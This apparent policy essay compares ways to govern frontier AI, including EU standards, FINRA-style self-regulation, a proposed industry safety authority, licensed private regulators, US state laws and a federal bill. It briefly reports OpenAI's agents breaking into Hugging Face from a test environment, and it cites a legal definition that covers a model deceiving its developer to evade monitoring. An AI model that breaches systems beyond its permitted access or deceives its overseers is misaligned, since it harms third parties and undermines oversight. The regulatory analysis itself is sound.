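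The public also has trouble reading the finished standards, because standards bodies fund themselves partly by selling them. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), an online shop's page for EN 18286, sells the text as a download. Charging for access is normal for a voluntary manual but awkward for a text with legal effect.

Two rulings by the EU's Court of Justice have made it more awkward to give standards bodies' documents legal force. In *James Elliott* (2016), an Irish builder had bought crushed stone for a youth centre, and floors and ceilings cracked after the stone swelled. The Court held that the harmonised standard for the stone was part of EU law, which gave the Court the power to interpret it. It also held that the presumption of conformity didn't bind an Irish court deciding whether the stone met the requirements of a sales contract. An AI developer could likewise satisfy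 a regulator and still lose a lawsuit brought by a customer. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), two nonprofits had asked the Commission for harmonised standards on toy safety. The Court held that an overriding public interest required the Commission to disclose the standards, even though the standards bodies claimed copyright in them.

The European Commission reads the second ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so drafts, minutes and experts' contributions can stay confidential. The Journal cited EN 18286 in October 2026. Citizens therefore have a strong claim to read the finished text without paying, but not to learn who argued for which clause. A Commission official told a hearing that a planned reform of the standards system would implement the rulings, which he summarised as requiring standards to be "public, free, and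 accessible" (EESC, 2026). Someone will then have to replace the lost sales revenue, and Orgalim, a European industry association, has asked for a financially viable solution.

### Measurements that nobody has agreed on

The hardest problem with a standard for frontier models is that evaluators have plenty of tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons or loss of human control, but no standard protocol that they all accept. Faster committees and free documents wouldn't solve this. Under the checklist the Commission uses to assess harmonised standards, tests should be reproducible and the wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices. Under the Act, companies are expected to evaluate models with "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art".

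The choice of test protocol can decide whether a model crosses a threshold. If a model has a 5% chance of breaking into a certain simulated network on each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in twenty attempts is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the threshold is a 50% success rate, the model is far below it with one attempt and above it with twenty. The tester also has to decide which tools the model may use, how long it can run, and whether to switch off its usual refusals.

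A standards body could settle these questions, and NIST and the Frontier Model Forum already work on some of them. But an attacker with more money can buy more attempts, so a committee writing a protocol has to judge which attackers to worry about. Developers would prefer a protocol that their next model passes. If the committee fixes the number of attempts too early, companies could meet the standard with models that a patient criminal could still use to break in. If it waits for better evidence, each developer will keep choosing its own number in the meantime.

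## Industry self-regulation under government supervision

A self-regulatory organisation makes rules for its members and disciplines them. A standards body can decide how many attempts a model gets at breaking into a simulated network, but it can't punish a developer that skips the test. Several American plans from 2026 would create a self-regulatory organisation for AI, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit corporation that oversees more than 3,000 brokerage firms. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency for the securities markets, supervises FINRA.

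### How FINRA deals with a broker

The US Securities Exchange Act of 1934 requires a brokerage firm that wants to sell shares to the public to register with the SEC and, with narrow exceptions, to join a registered securities association. For an ordinary broker, that association is FINRA. Before admitting a firm, FINRA checks its finances, managers and systems. Employees who sell to customers have to pass exams.

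The firm must then follow FINRA's rules as well as federal law. FINRA drafts the rules, but it must file each one with the SEC, which publishes the proposal, takes comments, and approves it if it is consistent with the Act. The SEC normally has 45 days from publication to decide, and can take up to 240 over a disputed rule. Some routine changes take effect as soon as FINRA files them. The SEC can also rewrite an existing FINRA rule on its own initiative.

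FINRA's examiners visit every firm at least once every four years, and riskier firms more often. During an investigation, firms and their employees have to hand over records and testify. FINRA can't subpoena an outsider, such as the firm's bank, but if a broker refuses to answer, it can bar them from the industry.

Most cases end in a settlement. If the firm contests the charges, a panel hears the case, usually one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, and it can fine, suspend or expel the firm. The firm can appeal to a council within FINRA, then to the SEC, and finally to a federal appeals court. The council can increase or reduce the penalty. The SEC reviews the evidence afresh and can cancel or reduce the penalty but not increase it.

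FINRA writes the rules, checks whether firms follow them, judges alleged breaches and imposes sanctions, but a federal agency can overrule it on both the rules and the sanctions.

### What a private copy would lack

AI developers could copy FINRA's rulebook, but most of its power over brokers comes from Congress.

| | FINRA | A purely private AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Membership | A broker can't do business with the public without it | A developer can refuse to join, or resign |
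| Rules | Bind every broker once the SEC approves them | Bind only members, by contract |
| Access to records | A broker that refuses can lose its right to work | Whatever the members agreed to |
| Expulsion | Usually ends the firm's business | Ends the benefits of membership |
| Lawsuits against the body | Courts give it immunity for its regulatory work | Ordinary liability, including under competition law |
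| Check on the body | The SEC can change its rules, reverse its penalties or cancel its registration | Courts, and the members themselves |

Compulsory membership matters even for collecting fines. FINRA once expelled a small firm, Fiero Brothers, and fined it $1 million, which it didn't pay. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that FINRA had no authority to sue for the money. Brokers pay FINRA's fines mainly to stay in business, so an expelled firm has much less reason to pay. A private AI body might be able to sue under its membership contract, but the developer could argue that the fine was an unenforceable penalty and could resign in the meantime.

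The American power industry has tried self-regulation both with and without government supervision. For decades the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) and its predecessor wrote voluntary standards for keeping the grid running. In August 2003 a blackout cut off about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and investigators found that several violations of those standards had contributed to it. Congress made reliability standards compulsory in 2005, under the supervision of the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, and a violation can now cost a company more than $1 million a day. NERC kept much of the technical work.

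FINRA is also an imperfect model for testing AI before release. As Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg voice concern over proposed FINRA-style AI watchdog* points out, FINRA generally does little to vet particular investments before firms sell them. It mostly supervises how brokers behave. To delay a product's release, an AI body would need a power that FINRA seldom has to use.

### The administration's plan

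Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* cites FINRA and NERC as precedents for a "frontier AI regulatory organization". Tech Policy Press' *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm* describes the proposed body as funded by industry, supervised by a federal agency, and governed by independent and industry representatives. The article objects that Google is also helping to decide which harms deserve a special regulator.

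Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, published a similar plan, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July 2026. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers. Companies would submit their models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. According to Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, participation would start out voluntary and become a condition of deployment in the United States once the process had been shown to work. The body could also coordinate a slowdown if it found major risks, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI oversight* (2026).

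The voluntary phase would let the body learn to test before anyone depends on its findings. But developers would be free to ignore the body during that phase, and Congress might never move to the second. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Amodei preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with the power to block releases from the start.

Three days after Hassabis published his plan, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a proposal on the FINRA model, which the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, was involved in developing. Officials then circulated a draft executive order calling for a self-regulatory organisation, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. An executive order could have given such a body official recognition, and perhaps made membership a condition of some government contracts.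 It probably couldn't have forced every developer to join, since the requirement that brokers join FINRA comes from an act of Congress.

The order never got that far. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, spoke to President Trump in the week of 17 August, and Mint reported two accounts of the call. A senior White House official said that Zuckerberg opposed the idea. Another person briefed on the call said he didn't ask the president to reverse course, only to appoint people who shared Trump's preference for light regulation. Either outcome would have left Meta with a weaker regulator. In an essay that month, Zuckerberg had argued that delaying a model's release by even a month would put American leadership over China at risk, which is a direct objection to 30 days of testing.

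*Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, reports that Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk also raised concerns with Trump. The three executives worried about who would run the body and whether it could concentrate power in OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Trump didn't agree to set it up.

*Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) reports that officials were considering two options by early September. One was still the FINRA model. The other was a voluntary scheme like American film ratings, in which a trade association's board rates films and cinemas choose to apply the ratings. No law requires a studio to submit a film, but many cinemas won't show an unrated one, so the scheme depends on businesses between the studio and the public. Cloud providers or app stores could fill that role for AI, although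 the largest also have a stake in the developers.

### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already discussed creating a joint safety body before Amodei called for coordination in September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry's Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. On 15 September, OpenAI publicly confirmed the work. The most detailed public account of the plan is 李's Chinese-language article *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, which relays a report by The Information. The White House had told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it got more involved.

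The proposed Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA) would have four main tasks:

- support outside testing of models before deployment
- set rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- specify how companies should carry out the voluntary promises they have already made
- certify independent auditors

These tasks would fill gaps in agreements such as the White House Accord, which requires each signatory to hire an auditor but does not specify who qualifies. SAFA could also replace each company's interpretation of its own promises with a common interpretation, which would make a breach easier to prove.

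In September, the working group was still debating whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members doubted that CAISI, the government's testing centre, had the resources to keep up, and wanted SAFA to run tests as well. Nobody had settled how the two would divide the work. The membership rules were also undecided. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers would probably fall outside the first round of evaluations, but that SAFA could cover them later if their models became capable enough. It is unclear how SAFA would evaluate the models of a company that refused to join.

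SAFA's sanctions are also unclear. Stan notes that nobody had set out its enforcement powers, and that the companies originally wanted a body with federal oversight. They hoped to launch SAFA by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Possible leaders included Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, and Beth Barnes, METR's founder, though the group hadn't yet approached everyone on its list. A respected chief executive might make companies reluctant to defy SAFA in public, but couldn't stop them from leaving it.

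### A standard-setter on the accounting model

Gadinis (2026), a law professor at Berkeley, thinks the federal government should be kept further away from such a body. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, he reads *Trump v. Slaughter*, a Supreme Court ruling of June 2026, to mean that every federal agency except the Federal Reserve now answers to the White House. He says the Treasury wanted a FINRA for AI that would report to a Treasury official. The president could therefore dismiss the body's supervisor at will.

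Gadinis proposes a system modelled on accounting. In 1973 professional bodies set up a committee in London to write international accounting standards, and for about 25 years it was what he calls "a club". The SEC refused to recognise the committee's standards unless the committee changed. In 2001 a new board took over. Its members worked full time, gave up their ties to firms and drew salaries from a foundation they didn't control. Since 2009 a group of securities regulators has been able to veto appointments to the board, but not its standards. More than 140 jurisdictions now require companies to use those standards. For AI, Gadinis wants a similar board to write the standard and independent auditors to verify that each developer follows it.

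This would protect the text of the standard from both the developers and the president, but it wouldn't make anyone follow the standard. Listed companies in the United States use accounting standards because securities law requires them to publish audited accounts, and the SEC can act against them if they don't. The American standard-setter also gets much of its money from a levy that Congress imposed on listed companies in 2002. An AI board that relied on donations from developers would depend on their voluntary support, as an industry club does.

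Accounting also shows that auditors themselves need supervision. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for providing it with other services. After Enron collapsed, Congress stopped relying on accounting firms to review one another and created a board, appointed by the SEC, to inspect the auditors of listed companies. Gadinis's model is therefore more independent of government in writing rules than in enforcing them.

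### Licensing private regulators

A government could instead license several private regulators and make each developer hire one. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, set out this idea in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). The government sets an outcome, such as a maximum acceptable risk that a model helps someone carry out a serious cyberattack. Private firms develop ways of achieving it and apply for licences. Each developer must follow the requirements of the regulator it hires. The government audits the regulators and takes away the licence of any that falls short.

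Officials would no longer have to design the tests themselves, and a regulator that found a cheaper or more accurate test could win customers. But a developer might also prefer the least demanding regulator. Nguyen and colleagues compare industry-funded evaluation with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when sellers of securities paid the agencies that rated their products. The small number of frontier developers makes this problem worse, because a regulator with three clients might lose a third of its income by displeasing one of them.

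The government could make up for this by paying the regulators, if it pays for the right thing. In *Both Eyes Open*, Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2023) compared two payment schemes using evolutionary game theory, in which players gradually copy whichever strategy earns more. Under "bounty incentives", the government pays a regulator for each unsafe developer it catches. But developers learn which regulators are careful and cut corners only with the careless ones, so a careful regulator catches nobody and earns nothing. Under "vigilant incentives", the government pays every regulator unless it finds that the regulator missed a violation it should have caught.

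Suppose, for illustration, that careful testing costs a regulator $8 million a year and careless testing costs nothing. With bounties, the careful regulator loses $8 million, while the careless one breaks even. With a $20 million reward for vigilance, the careful regulator keeps $12 million. The careless one gets $20 million if the government never notices what it missed, and nothing if it does. Careful testing therefore pays better only if the chance that the government notices is above 8/20, or 40%. The government can buy most of the expertise it needs, but it must have enough of its own to find the regulators' mistakes.

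#### The Californian bills

The version of California's SB 813 that Senator Jerry McNerney introduced in 2025 came close to a regulatory market. The state's attorney general would designate private organisations to certify AI models. Certification would be voluntary, but developers who obtained it would gain a defence against lawsuits over personal injury or property damage caused by a certified model. The bill was later amended several times, but the original design shows how a state can encourage certification without requiring it.

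Protection from lawsuits is a valuable reward for a company that fears large claims. However, if a careless certifier certified a model that criminals then used to damage a hospital's systems, the hospital could lose its case against the developer because of the certifier's mistake. The certifier would also have little reason to be careful unless the attorney general watched it closely, which is the same problem as in *Both Eyes Open*.

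The 2025 text of California's AB 1405, by Assembly member Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, requires AI auditors to enrol with a state agency before carrying out certain audits and gives the public a way to report misconduct. Gadinis wrote on 17 September 2026 that California had "registered the inspectors last week". He didn't name the law, but AB 1405 fits the description. Enrolment identifies the auditors to the state, but it doesn't establish that they can test a frontier model or give them a common standard to test against. Gadinis wants his board to fill that gap.

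Anthropic's draft federal bill would treat evaluators similarly. They would register with the Department of Commerce, regularly review each large developer, and report within 72 hours any imminent danger of the kinds the bill lists, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). The firm adds that the bill would override some state laws on outside evaluation, so California's register might not last long if Congress passed it.

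### How much power Congress can give a private body

The US Constitution limits how far a private body can govern companies that never agreed to its authority. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let most of the coal industry set working hours and wages for the rest. Four years later, it upheld a new coal law that let boards of producers propose minimum prices, which a federal commission could approve, reject or change. A private body can therefore help a government agency regulate, as long as the agency stays in charge.

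Courts still disagree about how much control a government agency must have over a private regulator. In 2020 Congress had a private body, the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, write and enforce national rules on doping and racetrack safety under the FTC's supervision. A federal appeals court in New Orleans ruled this unconstitutional in November 2022 because the FTC could not change the authority's rules. Congress gave the FTC that power the next month.

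The same court accepted the authority's rulemaking role in 2024 but rejected its enforcement powers, because it could investigate, search and penalise people with too little FTC control. The court contrasted this with the SEC's stronger powers over FINRA. Two other appeals courts upheld the law. In June 2025 the Supreme Court set aside all three rulings and told the courts to reconsider them in light of its recent decision on a telecoms fund, in which it accepted a private administrator's role because the government agency made the final decisions.

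Alpine Securities, a broker in Utah, brought a similar challenge against FINRA. FINRA had accused it of violating an earlier order thousands of times and was seeking to expel it through a fast procedure. The expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, and Alpine might have gone out of business in the meantime. In November 2024 the federal appeals court in Washington barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or the time to seek review had run out. The court thought Alpine was likely to win on that point, but it let FINRA's proceeding continue and didn't decide whether the whole arrangement was constitutional. The Supreme Court declined to take the case in June 2025.

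If Congress gave an AI body compulsory powers, it would be legally safest to let a government agency change the body's rules, direct its investigations, and review its most serious sanctions before they take effect. This is a problem for Gadinis's argument because the Constitution requires such an agency to supervise a private body that developers must obey by law, and on his reading of *Slaughter* the president controls the agency. A private body can stay independent of the president if developers are free to ignore it.

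### Expertise, speed and capture

The best argument for self-regulation is that the people who understand frontier models mostly work for the companies that build them. An industry-funded body could pay salaries that a government can't. Hassabis expects such a body to need substantial money for technical staff and for the computing power to run large tests. In *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, the advocacy group ARI accepts that the companies' expertise should inform the rules but says that developers shouldn't set them alone.

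Speed is a weaker argument for supervised self-regulation. A private committee can change a test in a week, but a supervised body may have to wait for its agency to approve it. If an AI body followed FINRA's timetable, the agency could take eight months after publication to decide on a disputed rule. Congress could let changes to test methods take effect immediately and keep the long procedure for rules that restrict companies. FINRA already files some changes for immediate effect.

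Supervision also doesn't prevent capture, in which a regulator starts to serve the companies it regulates. In the early 1990s FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, ran the Nasdaq stock market and policed its dealers. Prices then moved in eighths of a dollar, but the economists William Christie and Paul Schultz found that dealers almost never quoted an odd number of eighths for 70 of 100 heavily traded Nasdaq shares. This kept the gap between buying and selling prices at 25 cents or more, at investors' expense. The SEC concluded in 1996 that dealers had too much influence over the association and that it had failed to police them. It censured the association, which agreed to spend $100 million on better surveillance and to give the public a larger role.

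The SEC could force those changes because it had power over the association, but outsiders with public data found the problem first. Few outsiders could find a similar problem in an AI body, because the tests and the unreleased models are secret. An AI body would need to publish enough of its results for outsiders like Christie and Schultz to notice a pattern.

An AI body would also be easier for its members to capture than FINRA. FINRA has thousands of members, and its board has separate seats for small, medium and large firms, with more public governors than industry ones. Three frontier developers could make up most of an AI body's important members and pay most of its budget. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that only neutral sources should fund the work of defining "safe", while the developers pay for shared testing equipment. This division makes sense, since a company gains much less from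 influencing a computer cluster than from influencing what counts as safe.

Companies outside the leading three have good reason to worry about a standards body created by those three. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, has accused the dominant American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Meta can afford to meet almost any standard, so it objects mainly to its competitors writing the test. Public seats on the board, a right of appeal to an agency, and an exemption for less capable models would address much of this concern. A voluntary body could adopt the public seats and the exemption by itself, but only a government can provide the right of appeal.

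A body with early access to every frontier model would face security problems that FINRA never has. It would be one of the most valuable espionage targets in the world, and some of its findings might be state secrets. Foreign companies and governments might also hesitate to give their models to an American body that works closely with American security agencies.

### The early release under a self-regulatory body

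Suppose the American developer in the invented case belongs to a private body without statutory powers. The body has adopted the rule against releasing a model before an evaluator finishes testing, and it can fine or expel members. A panel finds that the developer broke the rule and fines it $500 million. The developer can resign, keep the $2 billion from its early sales, and wait for the body to sue. If it values its membership, it may pay the fine, but it is still $1.5 billion better off than if it had waited for testing to finish.

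Now suppose Congress has made membership compulsory for anyone who sells a model above the threshold in the United States, and an agency has approved the rule. The French and Chinese developers must also join if they want American customers. The developer can't avoid the rule by resigning, because it would lose the right to sell the model. If the body orders it to stop on day 10 and the order takes effect at once, the developer keeps about $330 million of the $2 billion. The same $500 million fine would then deter it if it expected both the order and the fine.

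The timing of the agency's review could change that result. If the order had to wait 30 days for approval, the developer would sell for 40 days and keep about $1.3 billion, well above the fine. Congress could reduce the problem by letting temporary orders take effect immediately, with agency review within days. The Alpine ruling doesn't clearly prohibit this, because it concerned an expulsion that could have destroyed the company, whereas a short suspension of one model does less damage.

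The French developer could report the breach without proving it had lost customers, and the body would bring the case. The outcome would still depend on the American government. If the White House wanted the model on sale, the agency could cancel the body's order on appeal, and under *Slaughter* the president could probably dismiss an agency head who refused to cancel it.

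## National and state regulators

A legislature can leave out the private body and have public officials enforce a safety standard themselves. In the United States, the states have gone first. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has most of the parts that such a law needs:

1. Covered firms: the law applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, if someone develops, deploys or operates the model at least partly in New York. Most duties apply only to "large" developers, with annual revenue above $500 million.
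2. Duty: a large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to cover risk thresholds, safeguards, outside testers and the security of model weights, among other things.
3. Evidence: the developer reports serious incidents to a new office in the Department of Financial Services. It also sends the office a confidential summary of the risks from models it uses internally, normally every three months.
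4. Finding of breach: the state attorney general sues, and a court decides.
5. Penalty: the court can impose up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.
6. Appeal: the developer can go to a higher court, like any other defendant.

Rivals and victims can't sue under this law. A large developer must have a current disclosure statement on file to operate in the state, but this requirement is closer to registration than to a safety test.

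New York's law lets each developer choose its own safety thresholds, as the Seoul commitments do, but legally requires the developer to follow them. The bill that the legislature passed in 2025 also banned deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments that Governor Kathy Hochul signed in March 2026 removed that ban and aligned the law with California's. The Department of Financial Services could still add some substantive requirements, because the amended law gives it broad power to make rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

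### The rules side by side

| Rules | Scope | Outside audit | Incident reports | Maximum penalty | Start | Enforcement so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Models on the EU market; strictest duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | No yearly audit; developers must evaluate the riskiest models | "Without undue delay" | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | Formal requests for information |
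| California SB 53 | Models above 10²⁶ operations; most duties above $500 million in revenue | None | 15 days; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | $1 million per violation | January 2026 | State is suing OpenAI, though not necessarily under SB 53 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California, with a link to New York | None | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 | Not yet in force |
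| Illinois SB 315 | Most duties above $500 million in revenue | Yearly, from January 2028 | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 | Not yet in force |
| US FRONTIER Act (bill of July 2026) | Models above 10²⁶ operations; more duties for bigger developers | Yearly; continuous checks for the biggest | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is at imminent risk | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order | Main duties a year after enactment | Not enacted |
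| Australia's plan (November 2026) | "Frontier AI" companies operating there; no threshold yet | Independent evaluation | "Rapidly" | "Significant", with no amount | Not set | Not drafted |
| China's generative AI measures | Services offered to the public in mainland China | None; some services need a security assessment | Illegal content; other rules cover cyber incidents | Suspension, plus fines under other laws | August 2023 | Action against thousands of products |

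California went first, with a law that Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes as mandating disclosure, reporting and transparency. Illinois's bill adds an audit requirement. It passed the state's House by 110 votes to none and its Senate by 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, so some Republicans also support regulating frontier AI. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* explains that a large developer can be penalized just for not hiring an auditor.

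Illinois also does the most for employees. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) reports that large developers must run an anonymous internal reporting process, update the employee monthly on what they have done, and summarise the disclosures for directors quarterly. Staff can also use the attorney general's hotline. This would help the employee described earlier, who wants to raise a concern without being identified to the company.

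China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services mostly concern what a service may tell the public. A company whose service could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration, reported in June 2025 that one campaign had dealt with more than 3,500 AI products, including small apps and agents. Chinese officials therefore have far more practice at removing AI products than American officials do. But the measures set no threshold for cyber capability, and they exclude companies that develop AI without offering it to the public.

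On paper, Australia's plan comes closest to a full safety law. According to Piper Alderman, it would require companies to secure their models, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, report incidents, publish safety frameworks, and keep up with new standards. One of the 18 recommendations from a government review of the OpenAI incident was to explore limits on how authorities could use what a company discloses about an incident or vulnerability. Such limits would weaken some prosecutions, but companies will be slow to report problems if they expect their reports to be used to convict them.

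### What counts as an incident

New York requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" within 72 hours, but it defines the term narrowly. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control over a model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring also counts, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Any other incident counts only if it involves harm from a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage.

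California's definition is almost the same. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, amendments limited some categories to incidents that actually cause harm. As far as is known, OpenAI's agents injured no one when they broke into Hugging Face. So unless the agents deceived OpenAI in the way the law describes, the company may have had no duty to report one of the most serious AI incidents to date. California's attorney general can still sue over such events under the state's general laws on unfair and deceptive business practices.

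The July version of the federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dropped the requirement of injury. Any loss of control over a frontier model now counts as an incident, as does any unauthorised access to its weights. Officials would therefore hear about near misses, which are the most useful incidents for preventing a disaster.

The public learns less than officials do under either definition. California's public records law exempts incident reports made to the state, according to CalMatters' *SB 53*. The state will instead publish a yearly report. California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the date for the first one.

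### Small fines

Legislators cut the maximum fine in California's bill from $10 million to $1 million. New York also cut its maximum fines by 90%, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. A first violation can now cost a developer $1 million, where the original law allowed $10 million, and the limit for later violations fell to $3 million from $30 million. A developer with $60 billion in annual revenue takes in $1 million about every nine minutes.

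Besides the fine, a state lawsuit brings bad publicity and compels the company to produce documents that victims could use in their own cases. That may be enough to deter a company from failing to file a report. A company with billions at stake in an early release would probably pay a $1 million fine and release anyway. The EU's maximum fine rises with the developer's revenue, so it still has some deterrent effect as developers grow.

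The $500 million revenue test would also miss a laboratory that raised billions from investors and trained a dangerous model before selling anything. The states would still require some basic disclosures from it, but not a safety framework.

### The federal bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026. It would do three things that no state law does.

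Under the bill, an official in the Department of Commerce would set minimum requirements for every large developer's framework, so developers could no longer choose all of their own rules. The official could also require each of them to wait for an outside test before release. The bill defines a large developer as one that, over 36 months, had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. Because it counts spending, this definition covers some laboratories that state laws do not, but it excludes any laboratory with no revenue.

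Second, the biggest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over the same period, would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organisation". This verifier would assess whether a developer's framework is good enough, whereas an ordinary auditor would check whether the developer follows it. The verifier could see unredacted records and talk to staff. At least every six months, it would send its report to the government and the developer at the same time. OpenAI can influence what Apollo publishes about it, but it could not keep a verifier's findings from the regulator. The verifier could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless it had reported the flaw and the developer had ignored it.

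However, the verifier must apply an odd test, under which safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model with estimated benefits of $500 billion and expected catastrophic damage of $400 billion would pass, while a less useful model with a quarter of the risk could fail. The people who benefit may also not be the ones who would suffer the harm. A fixed limit on risk would be easier to enforce because nobody would have to estimate a model's benefits.

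Third, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model, even one used only inside the company, after showing an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. The developer could get a quick hearing and then go to a federal court in Washington. Wilfully disobeying an order would be a crime. No other federal official could restrict a model because of such a risk. This would protect developers against improvised bans but leave the decision to one member of the president's cabinet.

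### How a market government can bind a foreign developer

The EU AI Act applies to anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. A foreign developer must normally appoint a representative in the EU whom the authorities can contact. The European Commission enforces these rules itself. It can demand documents, test a model through its interface or inspect its source code. It can also require a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. A developer can challenge a fine in the EU's Court of Justice, which may cancel, reduce or increase it.

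The EU does not need American consent to enforce its AI Act. Dario Amodei has asked for binding rules and Mark Zuckerberg has objected to delays, but Anthropic and Meta both have to follow the Act in Europe.

A regulator can make a company comply if leaving the market would hurt the company more than complying. Europe is one of the world's largest markets, but Meta announced in 2024 that it would withhold a new model there because of what it called an unpredictable regulatory environment. Australia has far fewer customers, and in February 2021 Facebook blocked news there over a law that would make it pay publishers. Facebook restored news about a week later, after the government agreed to amend the law. Australia still got a law and publishers still got paid, but the government had to negotiate with a company it was trying to regulate. Australia would do better to adopt the EU's requirements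 where it can, since a developer that already meets them has little reason to leave.

Safeguards built for Europe may also protect people elsewhere. If a developer trains a model to refuse requests for help with cyberattacks, it will probably keep that training in every country, because maintaining two versions costs money. But a European rule that requires a wait before release doesn't have to delay release elsewhere, since a developer can easily sell a model in America in March and in Europe in May.

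#### Models that stay inside the company

A company can do dangerous things with a model that it never sells. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a test environment, and a developer could use an unreleased model to build its successor. The EU Act's preamble excludes models used only for internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product to others and don't affect people's rights. Once a company brings a model to market, the Act's duties on systemic risk also cover risks from its development, but by then the development is over. European officials also can't enter a data centre in Texas if the developer refuses to let them in.

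California, New York and Illinois cover more of what happens inside companies, because they require summaries of the risks from internal use. But the companies assess these risks themselves, and the laws give the states no power to stop what the summaries describe. Of the laws and plans in the table with enough detail to judge, only the federal bill clearly gives an official that power. An American authority is also best placed to use it.

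#### Retaliation

A government that regulates foreign companies selling in its market also has to consider how their home government will respond. Canada dropped its tax on digital services in June 2025, after President Trump broke off trade talks over it. That December, the US Trade Representative's office threatened fees or restrictions on European companies in response to EU rules on American technology firms, and named Mistral AI among possible targets. The State Department then barred a former EU commissioner and four other Europeans from the United States over what it described as censorship of American speech.

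These disputes matter to an official in Brussels even though none of them was about frontier safety. A fine on an American developer could lead to tariffs on cars or restrictions on a French AI company, so q, the chance that the enforcer acts, depends on trade policy as well as evidence. The EU can resist such pressure better than Australia or Canada can. Several market governments would be harder to punish if they acted together.

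### Washington against the states

Under the US Constitution, a valid federal law overrides, or preempts, a conflicting state law. Congress has so far declined to use this power against state AI laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill.

President Trump then tried to do something similar without Congress. His executive order of December 2025 set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and denied some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement that federal rules override some state laws. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the agency has the power to override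 state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). EPIC is right about the executive order, which can direct federal lawyers and some federal money but can't repeal a statute. An agency's rules can override state law if Congress gave it the authority to make them, but a policy statement isn't such a rule.

A lawsuit can weaken a law even without a ruling. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's AI law, which covered discrimination in decisions such as hiring, not frontier safety. In May 2026, before any ruling, the governor signed a weaker replacement that relies mostly on notices to consumers. Colorado had already postponed the original law, so the lawsuits may only have hastened the change.

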